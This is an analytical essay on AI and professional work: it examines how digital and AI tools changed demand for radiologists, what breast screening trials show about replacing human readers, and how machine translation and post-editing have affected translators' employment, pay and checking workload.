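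At Vancouver's rates, reading time per item fell by about 21% for X-rays and half for CT. If the use of both had grown by 60%, total reading hours would have risen by 26% for X-rays but fallen by 19% for CT, because CT use would have had to double to keep hours level. A 60% rise in use would therefore outweigh some productivity gains but not others.

Scanners were getting faster at the same time, so it is also unclear how much of the rise faster reading caused. Comparisons between hospitals that went digital and hospitals that still used film give mixed results. At a veterans' hospital in Baltimore, scans per inpatient day rose by 82% between 1993 and 1996, when it dropped film, compared with 38% at a similar hospital in Philadelphia that kept film. If the two were otherwise alike, going digital increased inpatient scanning by about a third.

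The evidence from England is weaker. Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008), in *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, compared one NHS hospital trust that installed a digital imaging system in 2001–2002 with three that did not. Inpatient CT scanning grew more slowly at the digital trust than at the others. The share of outpatient appointments that led to a CT scan rose from 0.02% to 0.21% at the digital trust, but it also rose from 0.03% to 0.25% at one of the others. Collin and colleagues therefore doubt that the digital system caused the increase.

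Later events in the United States suggest that payment rules matter at least as much as speed. David Lee of GE Healthcare, which makes scanners, and the MIT economist Frank Levy studied insurance claims. They found that CT and MRI use had grown by about 6% a year for more than a decade and then slowed to 1–3% a year through 2009, according to AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs*. Growth slowed even though radiologists were still reading scans digitally. Lee and Levy attribute the slowdown partly to insurers, which had begun to require approval before a scan and to make patients pay more of the cost. Demand for radiologists weakened in the same period, according to Fierce Healthcare's *What's behind the slowed growth for imaging?*

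Hospitals also differed in what they did with the productivity gains. At one, scans rose by 30% between 2002 and 2006 and the number of radiologists by 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*. At another, each radiologist handled at least 35% more cases and the number of radiologists fell from 14 to nine, as Health Imaging's *PACS & Profits* reports. Faster reading probably increased demand for scans after hospitals replaced film, but the 60% figure is too high an estimate of the effect.

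### Has AI itself added to demand?

The available figures don't fit the idea that AI is repeating this history by making reading faster. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in a CNN article reprinted as GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) that AI is increasing demand for radiologists' services. If faster reading were the cause, radiologists would get through more scans, and doctors would order more because results came back sooner or cost less. But scans per radiologist per day barely changed between 2018 and early 2024, and waits for results got longer, whereas waits had fallen by half after radiologists stopped using film.

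AI may still save time on particular tasks. Lohr reports that at the Mayo Clinic, a program that measures kidney volume saves the radiologist Theodora Potretzke 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney exam. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. Chang used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift, and at that pace an hour saved per shift is about 20 seconds per scan.

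Other radiologists report the opposite. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI in the long run, told Issue Number One that current tools add work because someone has to check their false alarms and invented findings. These are individual accounts, and one comes from a man who sells software, so they don't show what happens on average. National averages don't reliably show AI's effect either, because only about 30% of American radiologists used it routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. If each of them read 10% faster, average output would rise by 3%, which a shift towards more complex scans could easily hide.

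AI is more likely to have added to demand by making scans quicker to take. Manufacturers build it into MRI and CT machines to reduce the time each patient needs, so a hospital can scan more people on the same machine. This lowers the cost of producing a scan, which creates more reading even if buyers respond only weakly. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growth in scanning to such tools but gives no figure. AI that looks for unsuspected disease could have a similar effect, because each new finding may lead to another scan. The founder of Qure.ai, which sells tools of this kind, says its purpose is more to diagnose disease earlier than to reduce workload.

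Both effects are plausible, but they aren't needed to explain the growth in scanning. CT and MRI use was growing by about 6% a year long before hospitals bought any of these tools, faster than the nearly 5% a year at the 170 sites. Most of the recent demand for radiologists would probably have arisen without AI.

### The 2026 dispute over replacement

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulations allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz wants AI to do the first reading of breast screening images and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, which could bring "major savings". Two other New York hospital heads supported the idea. One, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at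 high risk, a negative result from the AI his hospitals use is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But most women who attend screening don't have cancer, so the figure means little without knowing how many do and how many of those cancers radiologists miss.

Katz's financial argument is stronger than it may first appear because a public hospital system has a largely fixed income. As long as a radiologist must read every scan, a hospital that buys AI pays for both the software and the radiologist. A hospital that earns a fee per scan can recover the cost of the software by reading more scans, but a public system can't. It recovers the cost only if the software reduces other expenses, and radiologists' pay is an obvious one. That saving grows each year as salaries rise.

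Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered Katz at a conference in April. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Brunner said that radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would not rescue its finances. He is right, since 1% of the budget is $92 million and the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. But saving even half of that $92 million would interest most hospital managers, so his reply doesn't rule out a financial case for replacing staff.

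Radiologists also object to AI reading scans alone because of safety and liability. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that it would immediately harm and kill patients. Seth argues more carefully that AI vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so if no radiologist signs the report, it is unclear whether the hospital or the vendor is liable for a mistake. Seth also thinks AI will very likely be able to read some scans alone eventually, given enough testing and clear rules on liability.

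Katz would keep radiologists for the images that AI flags, so the two disagree mainly about when the rules should change and for which scans. Katz's examples were mammograms and X-rays. If radiologists kept reading CT scans, which take longer, AI could take over a large share of a hospital's images but a much smaller share of its reading hours.

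## How much image reading can AI remove in screening trials?

The best measurements of how much image reading AI can take over from people come from breast screening, where Katz wants AI to do the first reading. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), while in the United States usually only one does. A European hospital can therefore give one of the two readings to AI and still have a radiologist look at every image.

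In Germany the two radiologists read independently, while in southern Sweden the second can see what the first decided. If either has doubts, the case can go to a meeting where at least two radiologists look at the images again. Together they decide whether to clear the woman or call her back for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue for examination.

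The second reading finds few extra cancers for the effort it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of earlier research in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one extra cancer for every 2,300 extra readings.

The number of exams is also easier to predict in screening than in the rest of radiology, because a health authority decides which ages to invite and how often. Quicker reading doesn't bring in more women unless the authority changes those rules.

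### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women in this group had one reader instead of two.

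The radiologists knew each woman's score while they read her images. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots, but only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the software was obviously wrong, but they called back only 39% of that group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 human readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The table converts the main results to rates per 1,000 women. Each joint decision counts as two readings because two radiologists take part.

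| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second readings | 1,000 | 79 |
| Readings for joint decisions | 75 | 76 |
| **All human readings** | **2,075** | **1,155** |
| Callbacks | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The 920 readings saved were all second readings. If a radiologist must read every mammogram at least once, no scheme can save much more than half of all readings, so MASAI's saving was close to the maximum.

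The radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 compared with 262 in the other group. They called back 83 more women, with 76 more cancers found and seven more false alarms. The difference in the number of callbacks could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

The trial mainly tested whether a single reader would miss more cancers that then surfaced before the next screening. The researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more of these with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. Even the upper end is below the 20% limit, so the result meets the safety standard, but it doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers. Of all cancers found at screening or before the next one,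 screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading.

Adding the cancers found at screening to those found afterwards gives about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI only brought their treatment forward. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those burdens the women and adds work for the hospital. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which makes earlier detection the more plausible explanation for many of the 65. The next screening round will provide better evidence.

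### Other programmes

Germany's PRAIM study is more than four times as large as MASAI, but it did not remove any readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use an AI program made by the German company Vara, whose staff helped write the study. The program tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

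Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used AI and 5.7 when neither did. This comparison is weaker than the Swedish one because the radiologists chose when to use the program. Some used it mainly for the mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and got similar results with several other methods, but only random assignment could rule out other differences between the groups.

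Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Human readings would have fallen by 57%, and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. Reading time would have fallen by less, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. In the AI group, the program tagged 59% of mammograms as normal, but at those speeds they took up only 46% of reading time.

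Researchers in Denmark compared a working screening programme's results before and after it adopted AI. The reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and callbacks fell by about a fifth. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed. The researchers caution that results depend on the reading rules and on how radiologists respond to the software, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

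The British figures are similar but rely more on simulation. The ASCO Post's *AI integration in breast cancer screening increases detection rate reduces work burden* and the University of Glasgow describe Scotland's GEMINI study of 10,889 women, in which researchers used AI in live screening and modelled other arrangements, 17 in all. The main arrangement would cut workload by up to 31%, and AI helped find 11 additional cancers. In a study of past mammograms from English screening centres, AI cut reading time by almost a third in one part of the research, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

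These savings depend on having a second reader to replace. Korea's national programme normally uses one radiologist per mammogram, as American clinics do. When researchers there gave that radiologist AI support, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. However, there was no second reading to remove. An American hospital could therefore save time only if AI made its one reader faster or read some mammograms alone.

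### The work that AI adds

When software replaces one of the readers, its result can differ from the remaining radiologist's, and people have to decide the case. In the English research, a third expert was needed more often when one of the readers was AI, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. The researchers asked 22 readers to settle 8,732 disputed cases from a sample of 50,000 women. Total workload still fell, as MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports. But these experts also overruled the software in some cases where it had correctly flagged a cancer that doctors found only later, according to a summary by the French cancer institute, Institut national du cancer. The extra reviews therefore removed false alarms but also prevented some early diagnoses.

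MASAI and PRAIM avoided most of this extra work because a radiologist considered the software's advice before a case went to a joint decision. In both studies, joint decisions were about as common with AI as without it. Biopsies in PRAIM rose from 9.6 to 10.4 per 1,000 women with AI, although the increase could be due to chance. A larger share of those biopsies found cancer.

Even a few additional callbacks matter, because each takes much longer than a reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that Norwegian radiologists took an average of 41 seconds to read a mammogram, and they assumed that each callback took an hour of a radiologist's time. Nobody timed the readings in MASAI. At the Norwegian speed, 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women would save about ten and a half hours, and at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and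 colleagues assumed, about 18 hours. The 1.5 additional callbacks would use an hour and a half of that. The net saving is still large, but it would shrink if single readers slowed down because nobody else would check the image.

Hovda and colleagues used their figures to estimate how much work Norway would save if AI replaced one reader for every mammogram. They allowed a full minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. At that rate, screen reading takes 6.5 person-years a year, and AI would halve it. But if callbacks rose from 3.2% of women to 5.5%, the extra callbacks would take 4.6 person-years, more than AI would save. The saving would disappear at a callback rate of about 4.9%. In MASAI, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, so a net increase in work seems unlikely with similar software and experienced readers.

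Earlier software did produce that kind of loss. American clinics began using computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms, in the late 1990s, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Each mammogram already had only one reader, so the software replaced no one, and its marks gave that reader more to check. Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that after American clinics adopted it, callbacks rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of women and biopsies rose by about 20%, but the clinics found no more cancer overall. If each callback took an hour, as in Norway, the extra callbacks would have taken 31 hours per 1,000 women, far more than MASAI's radiologists saved.

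Medicare paid clinics extra for using the older software until 2018. Lång and colleagues conclude that using that software in screening could not be justified. Today's programs are more accurate, and researchers have learned to limit how often the software interrupts radiologists. MASAI's software marked only the roughly 30% of mammograms with the highest scores, and radiologists in PRAIM saw an alert only after they had judged an image normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

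### When software reads alone

The largest remaining saving would come from letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about three-quarters of those in the AI group had risk scores of 1–7. Radiologists found six of the group's 244 cancers among these 30,464 women, or about one per 5,000 readings. If nobody had read those mammograms, human readings would have dropped from about 1,160 to 400 per 1,000 women, which is 81% fewer than with double reading.

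That would have missed up to six cancers at screening, fewer than the 41 additional cancers the AI group had found by then. But the calculation leaves out symptoms. About a quarter of the callbacks among women with scores of 1–9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump, that the mammogram alone could not rule out. A programme that let software clear mammograms would still need a person to deal with those reports.

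A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as the only initial reader. Two radiologists and the AI assessed the same 55,581 women, so researchers could compare different combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even when AI was the only initial reader, radiologists still made joint decisions on the cases it flagged.

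The obstacle in Europe is now partly legal. Hovda and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring people to oversee medical decisions made by AI. They note that nobody has settled what oversight means, and that the requirement might allow software to clear low-risk mammograms alone. European guidelines still recommend double reading.

Some products already read other kinds of image without a human. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on a chest X-ray only when it rates it as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It cleared 28% of the normal X-rays and wrongly cleared about 1% of the abnormal ones. Most of these patients had abnormal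 X-rays, so the software could have handled only 7.8% of the total. At a clinic where 80% of X-rays were normal, the same performance would cover about 22% of the total. The share of reading time saved would probably be smaller, because normal X-rays tend to be the quickest to read.

Diabetic eye screening has gone further in replacing human readers with AI. Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so patients need regular checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office and reports, without a specialist's review, whether the patient should see an eye doctor. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinal damage, and the program doesn't detect other eye diseases.

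Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal images for damage from diabetes, in the trial that led to its approval. The program detected 87% of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91% of the others. About a quarter of the patients had such damage, so at those rates the program would clear about seven in ten patients and send the rest to a specialist.

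Specialists would not necessarily lose seven-tenths of their screening work, because many patients with diabetes skip the eye appointment. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the others. When so few patients would otherwise have their eyes checked, software that reads images on its own can add more patients to specialists' workload than it removes.

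### From fewer readings to fewer radiologists

Trials like MASAI can measure readings per woman, callbacks and cancers found, but not how many radiologists a health system will employ later. That depends on what managers do with the time saved and on how many women the programme invites.

With readings per woman down by 44%, the number of women screened would have to grow by about 80% to return total readings to their previous level. Norway invites women aged 50–69 every two years. Extending that to ages 45–74, the range that some newer guidelines recommend, would increase the number of women invited by about 50% if the age groups were of similar size. Total readings would still be about 16% lower than before AI. If Norway instead invited women aged 50–69 every year, the number of mammograms would double and radiologists would do more readings than before AI.

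Even without such an expansion, the effect on staffing would be small. Radiologists at Norway's breast centres also examine women with symptoms and assess those called back after screening, so screen reading takes only 9% of their time. Halving the reading would save 3.3 person-years across 70.7 full-time posts. That saving would be spread over 16 centres, and the largest would save about a third of one post. A centre that is already short of radiologists would more likely use the time for other patients than cut a job.

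## What happened to translators when machines began writing the first draft?

In translation, unlike breast screening, AI writes the first draft and people check it. Translators faced this change earlier than most professions. According to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Google first used the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT for machine translation in 2017. Machine drafts have since spread through much of the trade, and in the United States translators' share of jobs and relative pay have fallen.

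### From machine draft to finished text

In a post-editing job, software usually starts by splitting the text into segments, most of them single sentences. If the client already has a translation of the same sentence, the software reuses it. A machine drafts the rest, and a post-editor compares each draft with the original and corrects it. In light post-editing, the editor fixes only what is wrong or hard to understand. In full post-editing, the editor aims for a text as good as a human translation.

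Under ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing machine translation, post-editors are expected to have formal training in translation or professional experience. Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood (2019) recount in *Post-editing in practice* that some researchers in the 1950s instead wanted editors who knew only the language of the finished text, because expert translators were scarce. Such an editor can fix clumsy grammar but can't tell when the machine has left out a "not".

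A second person may then revise the edited text, but some buyers have stopped insisting on this. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), the share of in-house language departments that require suppliers to meet ISO 17100, which requires a reviser, fell from 23% to 18% in a year. The mix of departments that answered also changed, so the real decline may be smaller. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* describes a tender in which an EU agency, the Translation Centre, went further and asked contractors for texts that its own staff could use without further revision.

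Other software selects which sentences a person reviews. In the workflow that the translation company Lionbridge presents to clients, AI drafts the new sentences using the client's earlier translations, then edits and scores its drafts. People check only the sentences that the AI flags. A 2026 paper in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* proposes a similar filter to decide whether a translation is fit to publish. Several language models check the translation for major or critical errors, and a statistical formula combines their results.

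The strictness of such a filter determines both how many hours people spend checking and how many errors go unseen. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences contain a serious error. A filter that flags 80% of the bad sentences and 20% of the good ones gives people 230 sentences to check and lets 10 errors through. A stricter setting might flag 96% of the bad sentences and half of the good ones. Only two errors would get through, but people would have to check 523 sentences.

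Language models can also do the post-editing themselves. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) tests commercial and open models that correct a translation using the whole document, as a human editor would. But *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on AI tools for professional translators, warns that models sometimes invent corrections, which makes them risky for high-stakes texts. The editor of an AI-corrected text still has to compare it with the original.

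### How much time does a draft save?

Experiments from before today's language models found smaller savings than translation rates are now based on. Nunes Vieira and colleagues describe one in which Yanfang Jia, Michael Carl and Xiangling Wang had translation students work from English into Chinese, either from scratch or by correcting a neural network's draft. Correcting the draft was significantly faster only for specialised texts. For general texts, it took less effort but did not clearly save time. Both methods produced equally fluent and accurate translations.

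Masaru Yamada compared how students edited English-to-Japanese drafts from Google's neural system and from an older statistical system. The neural drafts needed less editing, and the finished texts contained fewer errors. However, the students found the work about as tiring and corrected a smaller share of the errors. A lower correction rate can still leave fewer errors if the draft starts with fewer. For example, an editor who catches 80% of 20 errors leaves four, while one who catches 60% of eight leaves about three.

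Readers may not notice whether a translator wrote a text from scratch or edited a machine's draft. Benjamin Screen tracked the eye movements of people reading Welsh translations of the same English text and found the post-edited version as readable as the one written from scratch. Gys-Walt van Egdom and Mark Pluymaekers gave readers texts edited to four levels, from minimal to full, and the readers did not always prefer the more heavily edited ones. A client who knows this has a reason to buy less editing, at least for texts where a small error does little harm.

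These studies are no longer a good guide to speed, because current models write better drafts and the participants in the timed tests were students. Professionals also see a benefit on some texts. In *QE4PE* (2025), an experiment on software that marks likely errors for post-editors, participants repeatedly said that machine translation helps with productivity and repetitive work, and some added that it fails on creative texts.

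In its tender, the Translation Centre, as the buyer, expected a full-time linguist to translate 500 pages in six months or to post-edit 800. Post-editing would therefore cover 60% more pages in the same period, or take about 38% less time per page.

Better machine drafts can reduce post-editing time only so far. The editor has to compare the draft with the original and then fix the errors, and a better draft shortens only the fixing. If a page takes 10 minutes to compare and 20 to fix, halving the errors cuts the total from 30 minutes to 20. A perfect draft would still take 10, because the editor can't know it is perfect without comparing it with the original. A client who wants to pay for less than 10 minutes must accept a quicker comparison or none.

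### Translator jobs in the United States

The economists Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey studied how machine translation affected employment by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation service as an app. They measured adoption by local interest in Google Translate. Translator employment did worse in areas with higher adoption. According to a Convoco article about the study, about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared nationwide between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

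A simple comparison of areas could mislead because a city with many new immigrants, for example, might have both more users of Google Translate and an unusual market for interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use Google Translate but affects translators in no other way. If employment still falls where the instrument raises use of the app, the app is more likely to be the cause. Both this method and placebo tests, which look for the effect in places where it should be absent, supported the result.

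The column *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) reports that better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general. Demand fell for all the languages examined, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. This makes it harder to argue that the work simply moved from translators to bilingual employees in other jobs.

The figure of 28,000 is an estimate of jobs that were never created, not of people dismissed, and the profession could have grown even so. It includes interpreters, who work with speech. Interest in an app is also a rough measure of what professional buyers do, since tourists and students use it too. Translators can work from anywhere, so if a company in Chicago stops hiring a freelancer in Texas, the loss appears in the wrong place, which would tend to blur the comparison between areas. ChatGPT appeared only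 in late 2022, so the estimate mostly measures the effect of weaker tools.

In *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) used online job advertisements to track demand for language professionals in 10 countries from 2015 to 2019. They thought machine translation could let many more people communicate across languages, but that its errors also posed a threat. Their data can't confirm or refute the American estimate. An advertisement may be for a replacement rather than a new job, and freelance work is seldom advertised. More fundamentally, Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured employment against what it would have been without the app, and vacancies could rise for years while employment stayed below that level.

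More recent American figures show a decline. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, published in mid-2026, the number of translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing. It has fallen markedly in the past five years, and their share of all American jobs is now almost 20% below its peak. If total employment has grown since that peak, the number of translators and interpreters has fallen by a smaller percentage than their share. Their typical pay began to slip relative to other jobs around 2010 and is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time.

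Those figures leave out freelancers, who do much of the translation work and have less protection when demand drops. The Financial Times also cites the Online Labour Index, which counts projects on the main online freelance marketplaces. New translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The timing suggests that language models caused the drop, although the index doesn't show whether clients stopped paying for translation or found translators elsewhere.

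### What post-editing pays

Agencies, which pass clients' work to freelancers, lowered their rates when they introduced post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian said that agencies in her field cut the rate per word by about half.

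A translator paid half the rate has to work twice as fast to earn the same. At the Translation Centre's ratio of 800 pages to 500, the translator would work 1.6 times as fast and earn 20% less per hour. The subtitler would need to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same, and at the Centre's ratio would earn about half as much per hour as before.

Some translators say post-editing machine drafts is no faster than translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that careful checking is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to question both texts at once. Others said they hurried to protect their hourly income but feared missing an error. An experiment by Jia and colleagues gives these translators some support, since the students in it did not clearly save time on general texts. But the complaints come from interviews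 with a few people, and translators who dislike post-editing have more reason to complain about it.

Surveys suggest the discontent is common. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites British research in which people who did more post-editing felt their pay was less fair. In France, 57% of respondents to a 2022 survey by the national translators' society refused post-editing work because it bored them or paid too little.

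Rates can fall further than working time because raw machine translation costs almost nothing. A client pays a post-editor only for the improvement over that raw text. As drafts get better, the improvement shrinks, and so does the most a sensible client will pay for it, even if checking takes nearly as long. Many clients also can't read one of the two languages, so they can't see what a careful editor caught. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026*, a 2026 conference presentation by CIOL, a British association of linguists, quotes a translator who said that AI errors are harder to detect, especially for people outside the profession.

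Payment rules and long training protect radiologists from this kind of pressure, but most post-editing has no such barriers. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse the work and leave, and that less skilled people take their place. The newcomers accept lower rates, and clients may not notice the difference for some time.

It isn't clear that the agencies kept the savings. The small and medium-sized companies that make up most of ELIS Research's survey reported lower profitability for 2024, but their gross margin on translation, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as translators' fees, stayed at 38%. That suggests their prices to clients fell by roughly the same proportion as translators' fees. The survey barely covers the largest agencies, which freelancers accuse of pushing rates down the most.

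### How much of the work is now checking?

Machine translation featured in more than 30% of professional translation business in Europe in the 2023 edition of ELIS Research's survey, 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2025, according to *The status of post-editing in the language industry*. Using machine translation can mean just glancing at a machine's suggestion for one difficult phrase, so these figures don't show how much translation is post-editing. In the British research that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, post-editing made up an average of 23.5% of respondents' work. Almost two-thirds said it was less than a quarter of their work, and nearly a fifth said more than half.

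Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators in late 2025, and more agreed than disagreed that their work, too, had moved from translation towards post-editing. When asked whether AI had made them consider leaving the profession, 29.4% said yes and 17.8% were undecided. Only 175 people completed the survey, most of them with long experience, so beginners' views are largely missing. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, translators' main national employer, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

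The most detailed recent breakdown comes from China. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' rice bowls?"), reports figures that Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, quoted from the industry's 2026 report. Companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation with post-editing, which leaves roughly 30% for other methods, chiefly human translation. Among professional translators, 99.1% use machine help of some kind.

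About 6.87 million people work in translation in China, and the number is growing by 0.9% a year. The value of the industry's output fell in 2025, so revenue per person fell too. Peng cautioned that the output figure omits technology companies that sell AI translation, so part of the apparent decline is business that moved to them. Those companies probably employ far fewer translators for each page they sell.

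Skipping human review may be spreading elsewhere. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are content with pure machine output and have begun to drop post-editing. *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, published by the large translation company RWS, still finds that 90–98% of users of machine translation or language models report some post-editing, but this is weak evidence of how much text humans review. A company that edits its contracts but publishes thousands of product descriptions unread would count among those who post-edit.

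### More checking in a smaller profession

The formula H = V × s × t shows how checking can grow while the profession shrinks. In the earlier example, a page needs 60 minutes from a translator and 15 from a reviser, or 30 minutes from a single post-editor. The table applies these times to an agency that handles 1,000 pages a month. In the rows with the Chinese mix, 30% of pages go out unchecked, post-editors handle 40%, and people translate and revise the other 30% in the old way. In the last row, those shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and better drafts have cut post-editing to 20 minutes a page.

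| | Pages (V) | Share checked (s) | Minutes per check (t) | Checking hours (H) | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine drafts | 1,000 | 100% | 15 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Every page post-edited | 1,000 | 100% | 30 | 500 | 500 |
| Chinese mix | 1,000 | 70% | 23.6 | 275 | 575 |
| Chinese mix, twice the volume | 2,000 | 70% | 23.6 | 550 | 1,150 |
| Better drafts, more skipping | 2,000 | 40% | 18.8 | 250 | 450 |

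With the Chinese mix and no growth in volume, the agency needs 54% less total labour but 10% more checking, so checking rises from a fifth of all hours to nearly half. Doubling the volume doubles the checking but still leaves total labour below its starting level. Volume would have to grow about 2.2-fold to bring total labour back to that level. In the last row, the agency sells twice as many pages as it did at the start, with the same hours of checking and little more than a third of the total labour.

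The increase in checking depends on what counts as checking and how much was done before. If half of post-editing is rewriting, the Chinese mix needs 175 hours of checking per 1,000 pages, less than the original 250. For a freelance job that nobody used to revise, the original figure is zero, so any post-editing adds review work.

It is hard to establish whether volume has grown enough. The article for Convoco cites growth in the translation industry from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, or about 10%. If the average price per word fell by a quarter over the same period, the number of words would have grown 1.47-fold. Buyers would have had to respond far more strongly to lower prices to produce the 2.2-fold growth in the example. Much of the growth in translation also happens outside the industry, when people put a menu or a letter through a free app. Such texts raise V enormously, but hardly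 anyone pays a person to check them.

The survey answers from Europe fit a shrinking profession better than a growing one. In ELIS Research's survey, half of the language companies reported lower revenue for 2024, with an average drop of 19%, while 18% reported growth, averaging 16%. If revenue was unchanged at the rest, the average company lost nearly 7%. Staff numbers fell at 39% of companies and rose at 11%. Among freelancers, 23% were considering giving up freelance work. About three-quarters of the companies blamed a structural change in the industry and did not expect business to return to normal. These are opinions and recollections, mostly from small firms and freelancers. Larger companies had roughly flat revenue, and those that specialise in speech were reportedly thriving.

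These conditions also make it harder for beginners to get the practice they need to become good checkers. Of the Quebec respondents, 48 could supervise students on work placements, and nearly half of those had become less willing to do so or had stopped.

### Where demand for people has held up

Some translators have maintained or increased their business. CBTI's *Enquête sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies sur les métiers de la traduction* (2025), a survey of 114 members of the Belgian translators' association, found that turnover in 2024 was stable for 31.6%, higher for slightly fewer and lower for slightly more. Because it covered only association members, the survey probably missed translators who had already left the trade.

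Law and medicine should be the safest fields for translators, because the harm from an error can far exceed the cost of checking. Both are among the largest specialisms in Europe, and ELIS Research found a modest rise in language departments that require a separate standard for legal translation, but this is weak evidence of growth. In the same survey, companies and freelancers were less specialised than a year earlier, even though many see specialising as the way to survive.

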